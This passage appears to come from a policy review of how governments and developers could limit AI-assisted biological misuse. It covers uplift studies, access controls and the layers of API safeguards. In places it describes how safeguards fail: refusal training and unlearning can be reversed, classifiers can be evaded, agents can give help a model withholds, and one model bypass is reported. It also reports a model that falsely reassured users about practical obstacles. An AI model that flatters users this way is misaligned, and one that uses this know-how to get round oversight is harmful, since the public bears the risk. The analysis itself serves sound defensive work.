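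They propose that hosts ask whether the user is trustworthy, and they base this on the system banks use against money laundering. A bank can't tell from a single transfer whether the money is criminal, so it verifies its customers' identities, monitors their accounts over time and has staff investigate anything unusual. It needs the monitoring to catch gradual misuse and the identity checks to trace misuse to a customer.

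One of their examples shows why the user matters. A scientist working on influenza vaccines will naturally generate sequences that resemble parts of the virus. If somebody who signed up to study mitochondrial genomes generates the same sequences, the host should ask why. The host can tell the two cases apart only by comparing the sequences with what each user said they were doing.

Feldman and colleagues consider filters too unreliable to make decisions alone, but keep them as a source of warnings for human reviewers. This seems reasonable, but a truly novel design from a trusted user might never raise a warning.

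They expect little inconvenience for legitimate scientists. Designs have little practical use until somebody tests them in a laboratory, and people with laboratories nearly always belong to institutions that can vouch for them. This argument is less convincing for researchers who work only on computers, such as those who build new models on top of existing ones. Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor outsiders, which might help some of these researchers.

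Under the access view, hosts would report little to governments. Feldman and colleagues say that hosts could start immediately by changing their terms of service, without any new law. At first, most of the information would go from the government to the hosts, which would turn away people and organisations on official sanctions lists. Feldman and colleagues consider a larger government role only for the riskiest models, with an agency vetting researchers itself and keeping a register of the models. The agency would need to know which models exist, who hosts them and who wants to use them, which is close to the information in item four.

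### The case for testing capabilities first

Reporting and access control take effort, so somebody has to decide which models warrant them. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) propose deciding this by testing what models can do before developers release them. They are mainly concerned with capabilities that could make it substantially easier to cause a pandemic in people, animals or plants, or other widespread environmental harm.

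They want evaluators to look for these capabilities "regardless of human intent", because a well-meaning scientist could also start an outbreak by accident. This is a problem for anyone who would rely on user checks alone, since a vetted laboratory has presumably shown a legitimate purpose but can still make mistakes.

Pannu and colleagues would ask whether an AI model can, for instance, help change which species a pathogen infects or how well it evades immunity. They think the lists of named pathogens that governments have traditionally used to regulate dangerous biology would work badly for AI, since modern biotechnology often combines parts of different organisms, and a model might help create something that is on no list. They also oppose tests built around particular attack scenarios, because nobody can predict exactly how a future terrorist or hostile state would misuse biology. They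 consider the question of whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" too vague, and hard to apply to a model that only produces protein structures.

A test result is of little use to an official who doesn't know what score should cause concern. Pannu and colleagues therefore want developers to set thresholds in advance and link each one to a response, such as restricting access or having the government weigh the model's risks and benefits. When they reviewed public information from 12 AI companies in March 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published such thresholds. They found no academic developer of biological models that had published how it evaluated risk.

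Pannu and colleagues want regulators to keep their approach narrow, using "a scalpel rather than an ax". They argue that testing every model for every possible accident or crime would be impossible, and that attempting it would sacrifice too much knowledge and preparation for disease.

Rivera (2025) is more openly sceptical of access controls in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research organisation. Rivera argues that experts have "little shared understanding" of the threat models for biological tools, which are detailed accounts of who could use which tool to cause what harm. Understanding is better for language models, where researchers have worked on threat models for longer. Without threat models, nobody can say which biological tools need controls, who should run the controls or who should have access.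 Rivera concludes that managed access is not appropriate for current tools, although Carter was among the experts consulted for the paper.

Much of Rivera's argument is that most university groups that build these tools couldn't afford the servers for an API or the staff to maintain it. They may not be good at judging which applicants to trust, either. An API can also prevent scientists from adapting a model to their own problem or combining it with other software, which is often why they wanted the model.

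Rivera's main example is AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaFold2. After *Nature* published the work without the code, a group of researchers complained in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had not received the code. They also said that a limit of ten submissions a day prevented proper evaluation, and that other groups would waste time rebuilding the model. But Google DeepMind now lets academic and other non-commercial users download the weights, according to Carter and Butchello. This suggests that managed access can address some of the complaints, at least when a rich company pays for it.

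Rivera, who holds the testing view, also objects to using the amount of computation that went into a model to decide which developers must report, as the 2023 executive order did. AlphaFold3, which mainly predicts structures, took about 1.4 × 10^23 operations and would have exceeded the order's biological threshold. RFdiffusion, which can design entirely new proteins, took about 2.1 × 10^20 and would have fallen far below it. Rivera thinks RFdiffusion may well be the more hazardous of the two.

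The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* made a similar objection in 2024, in response to the Commerce Department's plan for quarterly reports. The Center, part of the US think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), wanted performance thresholds that change as AI improves. It also warned that open-source projects, which may have contributors in several countries and no clear owner, would struggle to report who owned and possessed a model's weights.

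The Center objected to using computation as the trigger and to the burden on open-source projects. It didn't address deployment reports, so its comments are not an argument against telling the government about users and deployment. It agreed that collecting data about the AI industry would help the federal government.

Supporters of testing disagree about how regulators should use the amount of computation that goes into training a model. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) recommends that regulators begin with models trained using very large amounts, for example more than 10^26 operations. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) recommends closer scrutiny if a biological model exceeds 10^23 operations, if its developers claim it has worrying capabilities, or if they trained it on highly sensitive data. Regulators can already count operations,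 but most of the tests needed for performance thresholds don't exist yet.

That is the main difficulty for the testing view. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) judged research on the subject to be young and often speculative, with limited methods and sometimes little openness about them. This supports Rivera's caution about imposing controls, but it also casts doubt on the tests that would replace them. Rivera acknowledges that few evaluations exist for biological tools. According to *AI and biosecurity*, governments cannot simply leave the job to developers either, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly and often lack expertise in biosecurity.

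The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggests turning existing performance benchmarks into safety tests, which would add little work because developers already use them. ESM3's developers did this when they compared a version trained without certain viral sequences with one trained on them. The version trained without them did worse on viral proteins and about as well on others. Governments have begun to pay for tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the EU's AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, after an earlier contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

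### Where the views agree and where they part

A government could adopt much of all three views. Kolt and colleagues' reporting list already includes capability test results and the developer's identity checks. Carter and Butchello's approach requires measuring what a tool can do before deciding how strictly to control it. Pannu and colleagues mention restricting a model to specific users through an API as one possible response to a bad test result.

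Even Rivera allows for the other two views. Under Rivera's proposal, the Commerce Department could require private developers to report more, and to submit to testing before release, if their models might have capabilities of concern. If future tools turn out to be riskier, Rivera would have the US national laboratories host them under tiered access, which would spare universities the cost. GovAI also combines the three views in its recommendations for Europe. It wants companies to evaluate their trusted access programmes, to tie capability thresholds to specified responses, and to use a standard format to report uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other available resources.

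The company with the protein-design model could follow this combined approach without much trouble. It would first test the model. If the results were reassuring, it could publish the weights and send the government a few lines about the model's intended users. If the model crossed a threshold, the company would keep the weights private, vet its users and give officials a full account of the tests and the vetting before anyone outside the company had access.

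The main disagreement is about what to do while the tests are still poor, as they are for most biological tools. Carter and Butchello would have developers estimate a tool's risk from its purpose, training data and similar clues, then restrict it accordingly. Rivera would leave current tools open until someone has described the threat properly. Reporting seems like a natural compromise because it costs far less than running an API and doesn't require anyone to settle the threat models first, though it reduces risk only if someone acts on the report.

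The value of that compromise depends partly on whether officials can infer something about risk from the kind of people who use a model, as item four assumes. Sandbrink's distinction between helping beginners and extending what experts can do gives some reason to think they can. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an industry paper based partly on conversations with experts, identifies the same two dangers when AI agents operate biological tools. It warns that agents may reduce the expertise a user needs, which would make a developer's description of its users less informative.

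The access view depends on controls that work and on models that stay where the developer put them, and Feldman and colleagues accept that their checks can't reach a model that people run on their own machines. Kolt and colleagues, for their part, list misreporting and weak government capacity among the obstacles to their scheme. Four questions therefore divide the three views:

1. Does the risk of biological misuse depend much on whether a model's users are laypeople or specialists?
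2. How much misuse can developers prevent through the design of an API and checks on the people who use it?
3. Do models that anyone can download make deployment reports and access controls pointless?
4. Can a government rely on what developers report, and is it able to act on it?

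## Whether it matters if users are laypeople or specialists

Laypeople and specialists pose different risks, so an official can infer something about risk from a developer's answer to item four. But it isn't obvious which group poses the greater risk. A public chatbot reaches many more people who might want to cause harm, while a specialist tool could give each such person more help.

Simple arithmetic shows how these considerations trade off:

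added expected incidents = users × share who are malicious × rise in their chance of success

An incident here is a successful biological attack within some period, such as a year. The rise is a malicious user's chance of success with the model minus their chance without it, so anyone who would have succeeded anyway adds nothing. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Public model | Specialist tool |
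|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Share who are malicious | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected number of malicious users | 10 | 0.05 |
| Rise in their chance of success | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Added expected incidents | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

On these numbers, the public model adds four times as many incidents, even though each malicious user gains fifty times as much from the specialist tool. This is because the public model has about ten malicious users, while the specialist tool has only about a 5% chance of having even one. The table uses a higher assumed malicious share for the specialist tool because someone planning an attack has a particular reason to seek it out.

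The ranking could easily change. The specialist tool would match the other if the rise reached 0.2, meaning that one in five of its malicious users succeeded because of it. Attacks using the specialist tool may also be more severe, if design tools increase the maximum possible harm as Sandbrink feared. If each attack did more than four times as much damage as one using the other tool, the specialist tool would be the more dangerous of the two even with the original numbers.

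A developer's report can supply only the number of users, and often only roughly, because the formula counts everyone who can get the model, not just intended users. No developer knows what share of its users are malicious, and its records of rule-breaking give a minimum at best. The rise in the chance of success has to come from studies in which people try a task with and without the model. A description of the users still helps the official identify relevant studies, since a trial with undergraduates is weak evidence about a tool for virologists.

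Researchers usually report uplift as a ratio, but the formula uses the difference in the probability of success. If a novice's chance of success is 1 in 100,000, a fivefold improvement raises it by only 0.00004. If an expert team's chance is already 0.2, a 50% improvement raises it by 0.1. A large relative improvement for novices can therefore add less danger than a modest one for experts.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future laboratory study found a fivefold uplift for novices. One plausible reason the estimated risk rises less than the uplift is that novices account for only part of the risk, and laboratory work is only one of the obstacles they face.

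### What AI does for novices at a computer

The early evidence was mostly reassuring. Chan and colleagues describe a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that caused alarm because chatbots named candidate pandemic pathogens within an hour. Controlled studies followed. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement over the internet alone. The research organisation RAND had teams plan attacks with and without a language model, and the plans did not differ significantly in viability.

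Newer models help much more with written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, some for up to 13 hours. Ten people from outside science and engineering alternated between having access to several language models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked under only one of those conditions.

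Access to the models made participants 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. However, the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. Participants also knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions posted online.

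*Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, fairly qualifies the headline figure by pointing out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices still got most things wrong. A rise of 12 percentage points would still be large by the formula's standards if it carried over to physical work.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has found an effect of similar size. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The institute tested this in a real laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols.

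### What AI does for novices in the laboratory

The largest test of practical work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were in biological fields. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

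The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received safety training but no protocols or technical instruction, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

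Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better in four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, although it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also finished the cell task about six days sooner.

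Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74, which would mean AI hindered them, to 2.62. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more people completed the step with AI than without it. People with AI started more tasks and got further, but rarely finished more of them.

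The trial could have missed a benefit from AI, because so few people in either group completed the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial was also easier in some ways than an attack would be, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to connect the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

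A reanalysis published in November 2026 changes the interpretation considerably. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with a colleague from SecureBio and RAND researchers to study what the AI group had asked the models and written in their laboratory notebooks. They focused on a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before doing any practical work. In the original coding, 56 people had requested the right pieces but only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that poor practical skills were the main problem.

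But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. The notebooks showed that only 29 people used the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. So much of the failure happened at the computer, often after a model gave bad advice. The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because people who chose well may also have been better at the practical work. Still, a new model can correct bad advice much more easily than a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

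Confirming that the newer models would help novices more in practice requires another trial, and trials are slow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. It considers the cost less of a barrier than people assume, since LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for testing AI, cost an estimated $2.9 million. Delay is the bigger problem for anyone using the results to judge a new release. Developers released better models in the six months between the end of the trial and Hong and colleagues' publication in February 2026.

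Smaller studies are faster but give less conclusive results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which staff with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a particular protein fragment, using either an AI model or only the internet. Hong and colleagues note that earlier hands-on studies were rare and either had no more than ten participants or lasted only a short time. Transformer also reports that the AI Security Institute's internal studies found that novices "can succeed" at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI. That is a weaker claim than saying AI makes novices more likely to succeed, since five people in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks with only the internet.

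### Why written tests and laboratory work give different results

Part of the explanation is that a novice doesn't know what to ask. Experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and use the correct technical terms. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong and describe it before a model can help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the best out of the models even on written tasks. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and those who used the models most did no better at growing cells.

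Beginners are also worse at noticing bad answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model tended to reassure users about practical obstacles until they challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

Some skills are hard to convey in text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn to keep cells free of contamination, or to tell whether cells are healthy, by watching someone else. Projects also have many steps that all have to work. In a hypothetical ten-step process, a person with a 90% chance of getting each step right has only a 35% chance of finishing without repeating any. A good score on separate questions can therefore accompany a poor record in the laboratory.

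The tests may use data that is too tidy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) explains that existing benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for papers, whereas ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. OpenAI's new benchmark instead uses raw data from 100 routine tasks. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience of AI. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

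Some experts think practical skill is overrated as a barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. The Active Site trial gives this view some support. Its designers expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn the skill from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded. However, the same novices found the later tasks much harder than the designers had expected, so the trial doesn't show that written instructions are enough.

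Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This seems sensible for a public model, because even a small rise in the chance of success matters when there are many users.

### How much AI adds for trained users

Models now do better than most specialists on written tests of their knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped develop, covers practical problems in virology, and many of its questions include images. Expert virologists average 22.1% on questions in their own areas. The best model scored 43.8% when the test appeared in 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for OpenAI's model. Small differences between these scores mean little, because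 Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% or 59% depending on which version of the test Anthropic ran.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology test questions no longer distinguish one leading model from another. Recent gains are mostly on difficult questions that researchers think are more relevant to real risks. This is some reason to think that models are becoming more useful to people who already know the basics, though a higher score doesn't measure how much a virologist would gain.

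Chan and colleagues expect the benefit of AI to depend on what a person already knows. People with basic university training may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. A state programme might improve by only a small proportion, but that could matter more than a large improvement for an amateur, because the state already has the staff and equipment.

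Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 fit this pattern fairly well. Anthropic asked specialists in biological and chemical defence to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in adjacent fields. None of the experts rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. When Anthropic gave a similar assignment to its own science fellows, their plans were only marginally feasible, and they found they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions.

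Another exercise suggests that AI can narrow the gap between specialists in different fields. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the judges couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The result is only suggestive, because there were just five teams and none worked without AI. If the result holds more widely, a developer that reports "microbiologists" as its intended users may be giving them some of the abilities of a different speciality.

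Expertise still seems to matter for deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked each agent to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. They did much better with a one-sentence hint, so they already had the relevant knowledge. Specialists could often supply a hint like that, which laypeople usually couldn't.

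Biological AI tools can also do things that experts find difficult without them. Chan and colleagues report that AlphaProteo designed proteins that bound their targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier design methods. Researchers used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. But nobody has published a confirmed case of AI designing a new human pathogen that works, and Evo 2's working virus designs stayed close to known sequences. This evidence shows what trained teams can achieve with the tools, but not how much better they do than similar teams without them, which the formula requires.

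Skilled people feature prominently in known cases of suspicious use. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five potential cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic linked significant research of this kind to "state actors of concern", but did not conclude that an attack was imminent. It also acknowledged that intent was difficult to determine.

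Bettelheim and Owens cite a September 2026 survey in which more than 100 national security experts emphasised the opposite danger, saying that AI's chief threat was lowering the barrier for less skilled people and states. Five cases from one company are too few to show that the experts are wrong, especially since the company may find a research institute's long project easier to spot than a few questions from an amateur.

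Anthropic already makes a similar distinction in its risk thresholds. The lower threshold covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making known weapons. The higher one covers replacing the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached only the lower threshold. People with basic technical backgrounds are neither laypeople nor a research community, and there may be millions of them, so item four would be more informative if developers described users' training in at least three levels.

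The same model can also serve several of these groups at once. Anthropic released a new version in November 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explained that the two names refer to one underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A single description of "the model's users" would be misleading. An official would need one for each version, because the versions differ in the number of users and the help available to them.

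### When agents operate the specialist's tools

All this assumes that only specialists use specialist tools. That may change if AI agents can install the software, prepare the data and interpret the output for laypeople.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), RAND researchers Lee, Worland and colleagues asked seven language models which tool would suit a given purpose. Many scored around 80% on simple questions, such as finding a tool that designs proteins. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out what kind of tool it needed.

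The researchers then had agents operate ESM3 and EVEscape, which predicts how viruses might evade immunity. The agents could run both, but most were inconsistent, and success depended on the protein. Many failures came from mishandling data. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* similarly reports that agents in its own tests could use protein-design tools effectively but applied them inconsistently.

Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of biological detail in the instructions to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail did not reliably improve the results. If expertise makes little difference to how well an agent runs a tool, the distinction between lay and specialist users matters less than item four assumes. However, these were simple exercises with no human participants, and the researchers had already decided what to ask for. A layperson would still have to choose a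 sensible goal and judge whether the design was good.

Agents might also reduce the need for practical skill. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a language model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. In another project, agents controlled a robot that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. Such robots are uncommon outside well-funded laboratories, so for now they probably help trained people more than amateurs.

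Under the invented numbers, even partial success by agents would matter. Suppose an agent gave the public model's ten malicious users a tenth of the help that the specialist tool gives an expert. Each user's chance of success would then rise by 0.005 instead of 0.001, and the expected number of added incidents would rise from 0.01 to 0.05. That is twenty times the figure for the specialist tool, even though most of the new risk comes from the tool's abilities. The tool's developer would still report 5,000 specialist users, or fewer if it didn't count people who reach the tool through an agent.

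In Lee and colleagues' tests, models available only through their developers often refused to help or triggered filters, particularly when the work involved viral proteins. The protection provided by a public user's lack of expertise may therefore depend as much on the language model's safeguards as on what the tool's developer does. An official reading item four should ask the developer of a specialist tool whether agents can operate it, and the developer of a chatbot which biological tools its agents can reach.

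### Users who mean no harm

The formula leaves out accidents by well-meaning users, which also worry Pannu and colleagues. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, argues that AI will bring more people into advanced biology and encourage them to attempt more ambitious experiments. Some will be hobbyists, new companies or poorly funded laboratories with little capacity for biosafety. Sudarshan and Hersman call them "gray zone" actors, whose intentions are benign or unclear and who work outside or at the margins of normal safety practice.

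An official could estimate this risk separately by multiplying the number of people who take up risky work because of AI by each person's chance of causing a serious accident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,000 of the public model's users start laboratory work they would not otherwise have attempted, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a serious accident. The expected number of accidents is 0.1, ten times the expected number of added attacks. That doesn't make accidents the greater danger. Sudarshan and Hersman note that laboratory accidents are more frequent than deliberate misuse but usually less harmful.

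The Active Site results look less reassuring when the concern is accidents. AI did not help more novices finish the core tasks, but it helped more of them start, and people can have accidents without finishing them. The participants also had safety training and a properly equipped laboratory, which a hobbyist might not have. Reassurance from a model about practical obstacles would add to the risk, since inexperienced people are the least likely to question it.

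Professional status is only a rough guide to the risk of an accident. A trained biologist in an under-resourced laboratory may be more likely to have one than a closely supervised student, even though a developer could correctly list the biologist as a specialist. Officials would learn more by asking whether the intended users work somewhere with biosafety training, proper containment and a way to report near misses. Sudarshan and Hersman propose that anyone seeking managed access to a sufficiently high-risk model should have to provide a biosafety certificate or similar assurance. A developer that adopted this would have to find out how its users work as well as who they are, and could report this in its deployment plan.

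## How API design changes the risk of biological misuse

Every request to a hosted model passes through computers that the developer or its host controls, so a company can limit misuse even if it has misjudged who its users are. The design of the API determines what happens to each request, so two companies could sell equally capable models to the same customers and still differ greatly in how much misuse they would notice or stop.

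### One request, from account to suspension

A scientist at a small vaccine company might ask a hosted chatbot to compare several versions of a viral protein and run a protein-design tool on the most promising one. The work is legitimate, but someone planning an attack could send a very similar request.

The scientist's software first sends a key, a secret code that ties the request to an account. The key keeps out people without accounts and lets the company link the request to earlier ones, but it doesn't prove who is typing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A thief with a vaccine laboratory's key might be harder to spot, because questions about viruses would look normal for that account. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it paid outside firms to watch public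 forums and black markets for leaked credentials. An official would learn from a description of this step whether investigators could trace a suspicious request to a person or only to an email address.

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. It does almost nothing to stop a single dangerous question, but it matters more when a user needs many attempts, for instance to generate thousands of candidate proteins. An account that constantly hits its limit may also deserve a closer look. The official would want to know the default limit, who can have it raised, and what evidence they must provide.

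The request then reaches the input screen, which is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that developers train to recognise requests on certain subjects. If the classifier flags a request, the company can block it, send it to a weaker model or only record it. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an industry overview, warns that such filters can miss a harmful purpose that no single message reveals, and that they may block many legitimate scientific questions. An official should ask which subjects the classifier flags and what the company does with flagged requests, since "we screen all inputs" could describe any of these arrangements.

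If the request gets through, the model may still decline it. Developers train models to refuse by giving them examples of good refusals and by rewarding the answers that people, or other AI systems, prefer. Frontier Model Forum points out that this training changes a model's behavior without removing its capabilities, and that further training can reverse the change. Some developers also try to remove dangerous knowledge, either by leaving material out of the training data or by making a finished model "unlearn" it. However, a model can sometimes infer what the developer left out, and other people may be able to reverse unlearning with modest effort. An official would want to know which methods the developer used, because a model that was only trained to refuse still has the knowledge.

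The model runs the protein-design tool by sending it an instruction, known as a tool call. The company can decline to connect certain tools, restrict how the model can use them, or record each call. The Forum considers rules for this difficult to write because the tools have so many legitimate uses. Chan and colleagues add that an agent system built around a model can give help that the model alone would withhold. So the official should look for a list of connected tools and evidence that the developer tested the model with them attached.

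An output screen checks the answer before the scientist sees it, which helps when an innocuous question produces a harmful answer. Because the answer here includes a protein sequence, the official would need to know whether the screen covers sequences and attached files or only ordinary text.

Any later investigation of misuse depends on logs, although logging alone does not prevent misuse. A useful description of logging would cover what the logs contain, how long the company keeps them and who may read them.

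Reviewers, or their software, can then examine an account's activity over weeks or months. They might find that the vaccine scientist has worked on the same virus all along, or that another user keeps returning to one dangerous subject without ever triggering a filter. The Forum warns that suspicious patterns are hard to define without intruding on privacy or flagging ordinary research. An official could judge the review better by knowing how many alerts it handles and whether any of the reviewers are biologists.

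Finally, the company can suspend the account. This achieves little if the user can easily open another, so it depends on the first step. The company can also withdraw the whole model or change its safeguards for everyone. In mid-2026, a way round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that both models were available again by 1 July, with a new classifier in Fable. The official would want to know how long the company takes to suspend an account after an alert, and when it informs the authorities.

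### The arithmetic of false alarms

Harmful biology requests are probably very rare, so even a good classifier can flag far more innocent requests than harmful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send a million biology requests and ten are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones would flag about 10,010 requests, only about ten of them harmful. If the company suspended every user whose request was flagged, nearly all of those users would be innocent.

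But the company can't simply ignore the flags either. Suppose one malicious user sends 100 harmful requests, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier. The chance that at least one gets through is 63%. If the company suspends the user after the third flag, that chance falls to about 3%. (This is optimistic, because real filters don't fail at random. A type of request that gets through once will probably get through again.)

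The same rule would lock out many biologists. A virologist who sent 300 innocent requests a month would trigger an average of three false alarms a month. The company therefore needs reviewers who can tell virologists from attackers, and those reviewers need logs and some idea of who the user is. A developer that reports only its classifier's detection rate omits most of what determines whether the system works.

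The Forum notes that outright refusals may encourage malicious users to vary their approach, which makes misuse less visible, and that a developer could monitor some doubtful requests instead of refusing them. Monitoring alone would be reasonable for a vague question but not for a request whose answer could give real help with a weapon, since the developer would learn about the user only after giving that help.

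### What the leading developers disclose

The largest developers describe broadly similar protections. In July 2025 the Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, found that every member's safety framework mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs. OpenAI's framework also listed data filtering or unlearning, and adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on attempts to mislead it. However, the frameworks did not specify which techniques suited biological risks or show how well any of the safeguards handled virology questions.

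Anthropic's later system card for Mythos 5.1 lists real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from them, rewards for reporting ways around the safeguards, threat intelligence, rapid responses to newly discovered bypasses, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic believes that these measures make the risk of a catastrophe involving known types of chemical or biological weapons "low, but still not negligible". It also restricts much dual-use biology, meaning research that could be used for good or harm, although it concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the company's higher risk threshold.

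Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains the main classifier on data based on a "constitution", a set of rules it wrote to separate permitted biology from restricted biology. When the classifier fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a less capable model, which answers instead of Fable (Anthropic calls this a "fallback").

The classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but close to the boundary. Widening this "safety margin" catches more harmful requests but also causes more false alarms, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, the company deliberately blocked almost all biology requests. It then rewrote the rules with advice from inside and outside experts and retrained the classifier. In August 2026, it announced that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests.

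The announcement gives no matching figure for harmful requests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" could mean 90% or 99.9% of the time. That difference would matter more than the 85% for a weapon that could kill many people.

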